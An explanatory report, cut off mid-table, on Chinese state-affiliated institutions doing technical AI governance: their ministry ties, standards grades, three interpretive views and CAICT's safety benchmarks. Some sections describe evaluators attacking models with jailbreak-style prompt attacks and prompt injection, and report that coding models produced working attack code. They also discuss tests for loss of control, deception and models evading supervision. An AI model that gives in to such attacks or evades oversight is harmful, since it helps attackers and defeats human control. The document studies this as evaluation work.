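# State-affiliated institutions doing technical AI governance work in China

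## The institutions and the parts of the state they answer to

Technical AI governance is the part of AI governance that requires engineering knowledge. It includes evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or whether it behaves safely), technical standards, frameworks that sort risks and match them with countermeasures, and specialist advice to the officials who write rules. In China, bodies that the state owns, funds or directs do much of this work. They test commercial models, draft standards for developers, and meet foreign governments and researchers.

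Several other countries have concentrated such work in an AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that studies and often tests advanced AI. The UK and the US set up the first two in late 2023. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) identifies three core functions of these early institutes: technical research (including evaluations), standards, and domestic and international cooperation. Its search of open sources found around a dozen Chinese bodies that each did part of this work, but no single equivalent. China has since presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart, but CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, and its members still do the testing.

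### Who owns, funds or directs whom

State-affiliated institutions vary widely in how closely they are tied to the state. The closest tie is ownership, as with a public institution (事业单位), a state-owned body that works for a ministry or a local government but is not a government department. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is a public institution. According to its profile on a platform of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, it is directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which promotes and regulates industry.

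Government-founded laboratories are further from the centre of government. A city government, sometimes with a central ministry, pays for them, and their researchers publish papers and train models. Standards committees have members rather than owners. An official body convenes them, and institutes, universities and companies send experts. Alliances and networks link existing organisations.

Besides MIIT, four central agencies are involved in AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and generative AI services. The others are the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC).

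| Body | Type | Superior or sponsor | Founded | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) | Ministry institute | MIIT | 1957 | Tests AI models; advises on policy |
| CCID (China Center for Information Industry Development) | Ministry institute | MIIT | 1995 | Industry research; support for industry bodies |
| CESI | Ministry institute | MIIT | 1963 | Develops electronics and IT standards |
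| CNCERT (national computer emergency response team) | Technical centre | CAC | 2001 | Warns of security threats |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-founded laboratory | Shanghai city government | 2020 | AI research, including safety evaluations |
| BAAI (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) | Government-founded laboratory | Beijing city government and MOST | 2018 | AI research; meetings with foreign experts |
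| Beijing-AISI (Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance) | Municipal institute | Beijing city government | 2024 | Safety and ethics assessment |
| I-AIIG (Institute for AI International Governance) | University institute | Tsinghua University | 2020 | Policy research and international dialogue |
| TC260 (national cybersecurity standards committee) | Standards committee | SAC, CAC and MIIT | 2002 | Cybersecurity, data and AI security standards |
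| TC28/SC42 (AI subcommittee of the national IT standards committee) | Standards committee | SAC | 2020 | General AI standards |
| AIIA (Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance) | Industry alliance | MIIT, through CAICT | 2017 | Coordinates companies; drafts joint pledges |
| CnAISDA | Network | Unclear; has government support | 2025 | Represents China in AI safety talks |

Shanghai's city government funds the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Elmgren and Guest think the laboratory may also receive central government funding, since unofficial sources call it a national laboratory. A 2018 reorganisation of Party and state bodies moved CNCERT from MIIT to the CAC. Beijing-AISI is a municipal body, although its abbreviation suggests a national institute.

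A group of institutions under the leadership of NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC founded AIIA in October 2017, and CAICT leads it. AIIA is formally a business association, "driven by the market and dominated by companies". According to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), companies made up 511 of the 567 named members on the March 2020 membership list. But state-owned enterprises and government members together held nearly half the vice-chair positions, compared with 19 percent of places in the middle tier and 9 percent among ordinary members. The membership figures are old, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) still describes AIIA as a consortium under MIIT's guidance.

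CnAISDA is the hardest institution to link to a specific part of the state. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced it at a summit in Paris and wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish which department gave that support, but name NDRC as one possibility.

An institution may also work for a part of the state that doesn't fund it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory depends on city money but does a good deal of work for the CAC, a central regulator. It leads a working group on safety evaluations in the China Cyberspace Security Association, an industry association that the CAC manages. The laboratory and BAAI are the two vice-chairs of an expert committee there. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs WG9, the working group on AI that TC260 launched in spring 2026.

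TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, shows the same mixing. The second version, published in September 2025, carries the names of TC260 and CNCERT. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its acknowledgments include the most influential government-adjacent technical organisations, as well as universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

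Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, is the main contrast to these institutions because it is outside the state. It evaluates frontier models independently and publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. It does work with state bodies, and in 2024 it joined CAICT, through an AIIA committee, in collecting good practice for managing the risks of the most advanced models. But it has no superior ministry, and its research is not part of a ministry's programme. Its separation from the state is still a matter of degree, since Chinese universities and companies generally have closer links to government than their counterparts elsewhere.

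### What each agency wants

MIIT is responsible for industrial growth, and its institutes treat AI primarily as products that should be good enough to sell and use. CAICT is the ministry's main voice on AI. Its experts often publish articles setting out the ministry's view of current issues, and they contribute to policy and legislation. CCID has little record in AI specifically. Singer and colleagues found its inclusion in CnAISDA puzzling and suggest that it may be there to argue for development among members more concerned with safety.

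The CAC started in online censorship and became China's leading AI regulator. The 2023 generative AI rules require providers to test their models and submit them for CAC review before offering them to the public. The CAC mainly wants to control what those services tell people, but its power to block a release would matter for any other danger too. It is still working on binding rules. In April 2026, a CAC draft became binding measures on human-like AI companions, and the CAC has also proposed a mandatory standard for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written when the second framework appeared, argued that the CAC had stopped rushing out binding rules and was maintaining its influence through TC260, which was a fair reading at the time.

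MOST focuses on research capacity. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan set goals up to 2030 under MOST's lead, and the ministry helps fund BAAI. It was also involved in AI ethics early on. In 2021 it published norms, written by an advisory body led by Xue Lan of Tsinghua, that called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

NDRC sees AI as a source of growth across the whole economy. When the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 to spread AI through industry and public services, NDRC held the press conference on it. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists the press conference under related news.

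The State Council created the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) in 2001, and the market regulator administers it. SAC organises the technical committees and represents China in the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It has an interest in a workable national system of standards and a larger Chinese role in setting international ones.

These aims conflict less often than one might expect. The state reconciled them on paper in the 2023 generative AI rules: the draft was restrictive, but the final text called for equal emphasis on development and safety. For AI, general aims usually become technical requirements in TC260.

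SESEC (2024) says the committee works under the leadership of the CAC, SAC and MIIT. Its chair, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, the content regulator. The agenda SESEC (2026) published for the committee's spring meeting still lists him in both posts. The secretariat, which sends drafts out for public comment, is at CESI (SESEC, *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, 2026), an institute of the industry ministry, MIIT.

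AI is also only part of TC260's work. In December 2024 Wang listed four priorities for its standards: national cyber defence, data governance, the orderly development of new technologies such as AI, and Chinese influence over cybersecurity standards abroad. By the spring of 2026 AI had become a higher priority, and four of the eight plenary speeches dealt with AI security. By then the committee had published more than 400 national standards, on subjects from cryptography to cloud computing, and was preparing over 80 more.

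### One word for safety and security

The Chinese term for what these bodies work on is *anquan* (安全), which is difficult to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". A document from CnAISDA's launch in February 2025, which Singer and colleagues reprint in Chinese and English, includes a request for countries to 确保人工智能技术应用安全、可控、可靠. The official English version is "ensure that AI technologies are safe, controllable, and reliable", but "ensure that applications of AI technology are secure, controllable and reliable" would be equally correct.

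An English reader will take "safe" to mean that engineers prevent a system from doing harm, while "secure", next to "controllable", sounds more like a state keeping control of a technology. Elmgren and Guest cite the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who found that the Party has historically used almost the same phrase mainly for national security and sovereign control over AI. CnAISDA's translators used both "safety" and "security" for the same Chinese term, writing "AI safety technologies" in one paragraph and "AI security research networks" in another.

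Outside translators also differ. SESEC calls WG9 a group on "AI Security", while AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes TC260's priorities for "AI safety standardization". The newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses "Safety/Security". Context usually shows whether a passage is about models that escape human direction ("safety") or about hacking or stolen data ("security"), but a title or slogan may give no context.

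The translation problem reflects a difference in substance between content security and frontier risk. Content security means keeping a model's outputs within what Chinese law and the Party allow, above all on politics. Frontier risk means severe harm from the most capable models. Examples include help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or reverse it. A model could pass every political test and still give a user working instructions for a nerve agent, or it could refuse to give those instructions and fail the political tests.

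A single test suite can cover both political content and safety. FlagEval, BAAI's evaluation platform, has a category for "safety and values". In the 2024 documentation that Elmgren and Guest reproduce, this category covered outputs that damage the country's image, weaken the guiding position of Marxism or slander the Party and its leaders. It also covered help with crime, content useful for cyberattacks and the disclosure of private information, which a British or American institute would recognise as safety matters. The suite had no test of whether a model could cause harm autonomously or escape human control. Readers can infer little about frontier risk from a good overall score on such a suite unless the tester publishes the results by category.

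China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes this point most strongly, arguing that the Party's political goals remain central to the state's idea of AI safety and that key parts of that idea are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The regulatory record supports much of this, since the evaluations that the 2023 rules require are mainly about politically sensitive content. But the record also covers other risks. A ministry issued the 2021 norms on human control, and in September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological misuse of AI.

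Official texts often don't specify which risk they mean. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee resolved to set up a system for supervising AI *anquan*. The decision listed this goal among public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official in Jiangsu province then wrote in the *People's Daily* that the goal called for research on "frontier safety technology". Institutes can find support in such wording for work on either kind of risk.

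### Three grades of standards document

The importance of a TC260 document depends partly on its formal grade. Mandatory national standards, which have the prefix GB, are legally binding. According to SESEC, the committee's standard for labelling AI-generated content was the first mandatory national standard for AI. Recommended national standards, marked GB/T, are binding only when a rule or a regulator relies on them. GB/T 45652-2025, on the security of training and fine-tuning data for generative models, is a recommended standard.

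TC260 also issues technical documents on its own authority, including practice guides, technical reports and the AI Safety Governance Framework. These documents have no formal force. DataGuidance's *China*, an overview from a legal information service, describes the framework's first version as more of a general risk assessment with guidance for different parties, and not a law or a national standard.

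In February 2024 TC260 published security requirements for generative AI services as a technical document, which is a low grade. Providers still had to take it seriously because it specified the testing behind the CAC's review of new models.

A document's grade can also affect what it contains. The February document encouraged companies to attend to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and the use of AI to develop biological weapons. It set no tests for these risks, though it did for political content. TC260 then began turning the document into a national standard, which carries more authority. Elmgren and Guest found that the first draft, from May 2024, dropped the language on long-term risks. Four months later, the committee addressed weapons and loss of control in its framework, which has the same non-binding grade as the February document.

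## Three views of what these institutions are for

In 2024 TC260 dropped long-term risks from a draft national standard, then included weapons and loss of control in a non-binding framework. Outsiders could explain this in at least three ways. Experts may have introduced a new risk in the lowest grade of document, expecting it to move into higher-grade ones. The regulator may have wanted to reserve its stronger rules for political content. Or TC260 may have written the framework, which came with an official English translation, partly for foreign governments.

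These explanations correspond to three wider views of China's state-affiliated institutions. The capacity view is that they are building real ability to find and reduce AI risks. The control view is that they mainly serve information control and industrial policy. The representation view is that they mainly give China a voice in international AI governance. These labels are shorthand, and several of the best-informed analysts hold parts of two views.

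### The capacity view

Some of the most senior people in these institutions have warned strongly and publicly about AI. At the 2024 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". His audience was mostly Chinese, since WAIC was almost exclusively a domestic event before 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* A scientist who only wanted to please growth-minded officials would have had little reason to say this there. Xue Lan, who leads I-AIIG and advises the State Council, joined Yao and others in a *Science* article that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews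 for their study of CnAISDA, judge this group's concern to be authentic.

This view also needs a reason for officials to care about safety, because sincere scientists alone don't make a state capable. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025), Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, argues that Chinese leaders see safety as a prerequisite for rapid development. He quotes Ding Xuexiang, the top official for technology, who said at Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. He also points out that the national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products, and that China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. The last two figures show that the state is active,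 but neither separates frontier risk from content security.

The technical work is growing too. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier safety a month over the half-year to May 2024. Monthly output rose roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a Jewish World Review column citing Concordia's latest annual report. These counts cover the whole country, and a paper may not affect any test or rule. Changes inside the official bodies are more direct evidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. Concordia also notes that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

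At the first meeting of WG9, its chair Zhou Bowen called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Zhou also wanted countries to explore ways of recognising each other's evaluation results. Mutual recognition would be a practical goal for a testing body, because other countries would have to accept its methods.

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues disagree about Chinese safety work in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), and Paul Triolo sees this work as building capacity. Foreign observers had spent two years asking where China's AI safety institute was, which Triolo thinks was probably the wrong question. China often spreads the governance of a strategic technology over several overlapping bodies, as it has with semiconductors. In AI, the Shanghai laboratory builds testing tools, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks matter and why. Triolo also argues that training large models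 gives the laboratory skills an outside tester would struggle to acquire. Its engineers can inspect a model's internal activity and compare versions saved at different stages of training. They also know how benchmarks become uninformative when their questions leak into the training data.

On the capacity view, these institutions also help turn expertise into rules. Sheehan and Singer (2025) trace this process at TC260 in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. TC260 published its first framework in September 2024 and a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it four months later. Standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect within the following nine months. Ten days after the second framework came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards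 much faster than the US does with comparable documents. Standards suit a government that wants both growth and safety, because experts can draft them with companies and revise them often. TC260's work on AI agents seems to be following the same route, since AI Safety in China describes a committee report that proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two.

Holders of this view have to explain why the severe risks still rank so low. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control but made it a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. The same think tank had tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. This evidence is consistent with the think tank taking frontier risk seriously where it can already measure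 it, but also with it having other priorities.

### The control view

In July 2025, Alex Colville of China Media Project argued against what he saw as a growing belief that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. His targets included Matt Sheehan, who wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 that Chinese thinking about catastrophic risk had shifted significantly, as well as Scott Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

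Colville starts from the standard behind the CAC's pre-release review, known as filing. The standard lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the 17 companies that signed AIIA's safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the standard. Colville concludes that the companies probably understood "safety" in the pledge as a Party-led project that puts political security first. He then asked three Chinese models, in English, about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's efforts, while Alibaba's named some and added official initiatives.

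The answers show that the content rules affect finished products. The inference about the pledge is weaker, because a company can help write a political test and also sign a pledge about dangerous capabilities, and it may mean something different by "safety" in each. Colville himself grants that some of the 31 risks match international standards.

In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, goes further and calls China's AI governance framework "an instrument of political control". The argument is more about the political system than any particular test. Remler argues that the Party tolerates no independent centre of power, so the rules exist to keep AI systems supportive of its authority and open to state inspection, and technical standards turn those aims into tests. Remler cites TC260's second framework, which lists "challenges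 to existing social order" among its risks. Sheehan and Singer found that the same document's discussion of social risks covered falling demand for labour, weaker independent learning and emotional dependence on AI, which also worry democratic governments.

Alvin Wang Graylin writes in an account of WAIC 2026 that people close to the regulators said "safety" in practice meant security and information control. Leading Chinese laboratories treated safety as a matter of compliance and gave little attention to weapons misuse. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, although it was gaining attention in some safety institutions, the kind of institution that the capacity view is about.

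The other half of the control view is industrial policy. In ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, Nick Corvino looked at the market for help with CAC filing. Vendors quoted roughly 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare the paperwork for a generative AI service. Many local governments now require a successful filing before a company can apply for certain rewards or subsidised computing power, in some cases worth hundreds of thousands of yuan or more. Passing the safety review can therefore help a company get state support. Corvino also found that regulators had barely reacted when leading Chinese companies did badly on tests of frontier risk. He was writing in March 2026, before the CAC flagged loss of control that September.

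A Party that wants to control information has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody can control. Sheehan and Singer note that an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's. Finding some frontier research therefore doesn't refute the control view. A better test of that view is which risks can stop a model from being released.

### The representation view

When AI safety institutes began to form an international network, China was not part of it. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presented CnAISDA as a way for China to take part in international discussions of AI safety. At the time, the Paris summit was days away, and it was still unclear who would represent China there.

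Singer and colleagues developed this into the fullest statement of the representation view. The British and American institutes both test models and meet foreign counterparts, but they argue that CnAISDA was set up mainly for the meetings. It lets China take part in talks about frontier AI without imposing binding safety requirements that could hold back Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues call it a "passport" for the Party leadership and think officials backed it mainly because they wanted to take part in global governance. In AI Frontiers, they add that the Party's 2024 call for an AI safety supervision system had led many observers to expect a body that would test frontier models, but CnAISDA was more of a platform for engagement.

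This arrangement requires little of a government whose first priority is growth. Chinese experts learn what other countries are testing and can influence shared standards, while the members of CnAISDA keep their existing jobs.

Other writers apply similar reasoning to China's wider ambitions as a rule-maker. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a bid to compete with the US on global AI governance and sees it as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, says that as Chinese models approach the frontier, leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share their concerns about safety,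 particularly in countries where Chinese companies hope to find users. On this reasoning, safety research can be useful to Beijing even if it never changes a Chinese model. Lu doesn't claim to know whether the new emphasis on safety is strategic or opportunistic, or whether action will follow.

Some critics hold a more hostile version of this view. One, quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), said that Beijing had used talks with the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the US, and had often sent diplomats with no technical background. She would judge whether future talks are serious by whether technical experts attend. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, sees little willingness in China to make and keep robust safety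 commitments. But China could meet the first critic's test, since CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could supply technical experts.

The representation view explains CnAISDA better than it explains the older institutions. CAICT and TC260 existed long before governments held summits on AI safety. Sheehan and Singer considered whether TC260's second framework was mainly diplomacy and concluded that its main audience was Chinese. The framework does call for international cooperation, and it says the first version was meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But China released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the UN General Assembly the following week, and the first version had already led to domestic standards.

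It is also unclear how much Beijing depends on CnAISDA. In September 2025, Geopolitechs expected the planned world organisation to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. But at WAIC 2026, Triolo found CnAISDA still taking part in workshops and dialogues alongside the testing bodies.

### Analysts who hold parts of two views

Singer and colleagues hold the representation view of the state's motives and something close to the capacity view of the experts involved. They rightly see these views as compatible, since a government can support an organisation to gain representation abroad, and the scientists it sends can use their new standing to argue for stricter rules at home. In AI Frontiers, they call the Shanghai laboratory's evaluations a promising signal but find that CnAISDA itself had taken little substantive action.

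Sheehan and Singer take the capacity view of standards and accept much of the control view of binding regulation. They write that political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests how the two views fit together. Regulators first built their system of registration, testing and standards to protect existing information controls. They have since used the same tools for labelling, companion chatbots and, increasingly, AI agents. If Sheehan is right, institutions created for political control could later enforce rules on frontier risk without much redesign.

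Graylin takes the control view of domestic regulation and a version of the representation view of WAICO. He accepts that China intends WAICO to set standards and create dependencies before the UN process produces anything binding, but he thinks WAICO's programme is close enough to the UN's to justify working with it.

Graylin and Triolo attended the same conference but came away with different impressions of Chinese safety work, largely because Graylin's evidence is mainly about commercial laboratories and regulators, while Triolo's is mainly about institutes that evaluate models. Their accounts could both be accurate, because an institute can study loss of control for years without any company having to respond. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory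 approval. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue* also finds that Beijing has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risk.

### Where the predictions differ

Speeches are poor evidence for choosing between the views. At WAIC 2026, Xi Jinping made his first known reference to loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina. Someone who holds the capacity view can read this as support from the top for technical safety work. But Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, so the speech is also compatible with the control view. It fits the representation view too, since Xi was also addressing foreign governments.

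Institutional behaviour is more informative. The predictions below follow from each view, though not all of its holders have put them in these terms. Any non-binding document might eventually bind someone, so any test of the capacity view needs a reasonable time limit. Labelling offers a rough yardstick, since it went from TC260's first framework to standards in force in about a year.

| Question | Capacity view | Control view | Representation view |
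|---|---|---|---|
| What do the tests measure? | Frontier risks take up a growing share of the tests actually run | Political content dominates the tests that decide whether a model can launch | Frontier tests follow foreign topics and methods, with results timed for international events |
| Do the documents bind developers? | Severe risks move from frameworks into standards that regulators enforce | Binding requirements stay centred on content and state oversight | Ambitious language appears in texts for foreign readers, with few new duties at home |
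| Does CnAISDA do its own work? | It gains staff and money, and runs joint evaluations | It stays within limits set by ministries and gains no independent authority | It hosts meetings and issues statements while its members do the testing |
| Do ministry ties change findings? | Rarely; the ties mainly help research reach rule-makers | Often; researchers avoid sensitive subjects and withhold results that would hurt favoured companies | Mainly in international settings, where ministries decide who speaks and what they can offer |
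| Is standards work abroad technical or political? | Mostly technical, with test methods that other countries can use | Political, with proposals that favour state control and Chinese technology | Political, with more effort spent on leadership posts and visibility than on the content of standards |
| Can outsiders check the work? | Increasingly, because institutes publish methods and results for named models | Rarely, because regulators and institutes keep questions and results to themselves | Selectively, with good access to experts and events but little to the underlying data |

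## What CAICT tests and what it does for the industry ministry

CAICT has evaluated AI systems since 2018 and has published safety results since April 2024. Most of its tests measure compliance with Chinese rules or product quality. The main exception is a 2025 round that tested how easily people could get coding models to write attack code.

### Three jobs for MIIT

CAICT's oldest job for the ministry is policy research. Its November 2023 paper on large models discussed humans losing control of AI, and linked this risk to the difficulty of predicting what a system will be able to do after training. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that the paper also covered sexist stereotypes, help with cyberattacks and widening gaps between countries.

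Two CAICT reports from January 2026 show how closely its research follows MIIT's interests. *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), on the development of the AI industry, describes AI moving from being capable to being useful. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), on safety governance, sets out what companies should do when they develop, deploy and use AI, with separate advice for finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecoms. It presents safety as a condition for AI's economic benefits. Its four authors came from CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

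CAICT's second job is testing and certification. It houses an MIIT "key laboratory" for evaluating AI, which tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies in 2021. Those "trustworthy AI" tests mainly concerned usefulness, such as the quality of machine translation. By March 2024 CAICT had also evaluated more than 60 large models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax.

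CAICT also runs the industry alliance AIIA. CAICT provides the secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is AIIA's secretary-general. Through the alliance, CAICT can recruit companies for tests and draft joint promises with them. Some of the alliance's projects have few visible results. In October 2023, AIIA announced a "Deep Alignment" project to produce a guide and tools for aligning general-purpose AI with human values, but a year later Elmgren and Guest could find no outputs from it.

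### From question to certificate

CAICT's evaluation platform is named Fangsheng (方升) after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. It is the third version of a system that CAICT launched in 2022, and BAAI and Tianjin University helped develop it. Fangsheng covers a model's capabilities, its readiness for commercial use and its safety. In a 2024 report on the platform, CAICT listed support for regulation among its four purposes and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concern that AI could take over from humanity.

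The safety component is the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT and an AIIA committee originally published separately. In 2024 it had 400,000 Chinese-language questions across text, images and video, in three sections:

- Social ethics covered bias, insults, and mental and physical health.
- Data security covered personal privacy and company secrets.
- "Bottom lines and red lines" covered politically sensitive and illegal content.

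In August 2024 CAICT added attack methods, which present a harmful request in a form meant to get past a model's safeguards. One is prompt injection, in which the tester plants instructions in the text the model processes. By January 2026 CAICT had more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods, and said that more than 30 organisations had joined it in launching the benchmark.

One part of the ethics section, headed "AI consciousness", looks like a test for loss of control. It covered "anti-human inclinations" and 权利诉求, "appeals for rights". Elmgren and Guest considered whether the second phrase was a misprint for 权力诉求, "power-seeking", which sounds identical. CAICT's graphic had other typos, but they thought "appeals for rights" was more likely. On either reading, the questions seem to test what a model writes about itself and humans. That is weak evidence about the risk of losing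 control, because a model may write hostile sentences without being able to act on them, or write politely while evading supervision.

CAICT published the first results in April 2024. The round used 7,343 questions in 12 categories, including ethnic bias, pornographic content, intellectual property and dangerous chemicals. None of the categories was named political content, although the full benchmark had a section on values and illegal activity. Seven of the eight models tested were Chinese, including one each from BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the eighth was Llama 2, from the American company Meta.

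Each model received two scores. The Responsibility Score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score also counts the questions that it refuses to answer. CAICT anonymised the scores, but an invented example with the round's real number of questions shows how they work. Suppose a model answers 5,140 of the 7,343 questions well, refuses 1,469 and answers the other 734 badly:

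- Responsibility Score: 5,140 ÷ 7,343 = 70 percent
- Safety Score: (5,140 + 1,469) ÷ 7,343 = 90 percent

The 20-point gap between the safety and responsibility scores is the refusal rate. A model that refused every question would score 100 percent for safety and zero for responsibility, so the Safety Score means little by itself. Both scores also weight all bad answers equally, so instructions for making a dangerous chemical would lower a model's scores no more than a sexist remark would.

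Companies choose whether to take part in CAICT's assessments. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that commercial incentives are an important reason to do so, because companies can show a good score to potential customers. In March 2024, for example, a Chinese technology site ran the headline "Highest level!" when a Baidu cloud product passed CAICT's assessment of knowledge management. Such a result shows that one product reached a certain grade on one assessment. It doesn't permit the company to launch the product, because the CAC carries out the pre-release review.

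### What later rounds covered

Chinese organisations have launched several safety benchmarks but have not always maintained them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, reviewed three of them in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and found that CAICT updated its benchmark by far the most regularly. He also thought its scope was shrinking, because the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact. He later withdrew that criticism in ChinAI because he had missed CAICT's tests of coding models.

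Hallucination is still a large part of the published results. In one set of tests, all 15 models had hallucination rates above 10 percent, and CAICT put the rate for models that also handle images at over 30 percent. The figures are useful to a hospital or bank that wants to buy a model, but they are almost no help in assessing risks from weapons or loss of control.

CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, jointly tested the content security of DeepSeek's R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out its working before it answers. They found sensitive content in 6 percent of its reasoning processes and called this a "new type of content security risk". The concern is that a model may show the user unacceptable working before giving an acceptable answer.

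CAICT's research with companies has a similar emphasis. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of short factual questions on safety knowledge, particularly law, policy and ethics. Most of its authors worked at Alibaba and two at CAICT. They argue that accurate knowledge of these subjects is crucial for a model to operate "safely and compliantly within specific regions". This is reasonable to test before releasing a chatbot in China, but it is mainly a test of compliance.

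### The coding models of July 2025

In July 2025, CAICT graded 15 open-source coding models, the closest it has come to a frontier risk test. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT published the full results in November, with a warning that such models could enable widespread autonomous cyberattacks.

CAICT built the coding questions by turning code fragments from open-source projects into risky samples, then using prompt attacks to generate malicious instructions. It says the set has over 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 attack methods.

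Concordia AI reports how the models performed on three kinds of task. In the first, a user described a program in words and the model wrote it. People without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could cause real harm without changes. When testers used advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. In the second, the models were asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, and they resisted 53.7 percent of these requests. In the third, the models explained code in words. They made errors, but this task offered less scope for misuse.

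CAICT rated one model as "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. So 11 of the 15 models, all from companies that China regards as national successes, had at least a medium risk. CAICT would have had little reason to publish these results if it existed only to promote Chinese products.

The grades are harder to interpret than the task results. CAICT's assessment combined tests for malfunctions, such as faulty code, with tests for misuse, so a "high" grade doesn't show how far a model would help an attacker. Writing working attack code is also only one step in breaking into a defended network, and the results don't show whether the models could manage the other steps.

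*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates what the model can do separately from how well it resists misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and that its safeguards and security were mixed. GLM-5.2 is much newer than any model CAICT tested in its 2025 round, whose results are now a poor guide to the risk from current Chinese models.

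### The 2026 round

In 2025, CAICT reorganised the benchmark into five dimensions, which it lists as content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. With the additions of February 2026, the design covers the main frontier risks, at least by name.

The tests that CAICT offered to companies that year had a different set of five categories. ChinAI gives examples from each:

| Category | Example of a test |
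|---|---|
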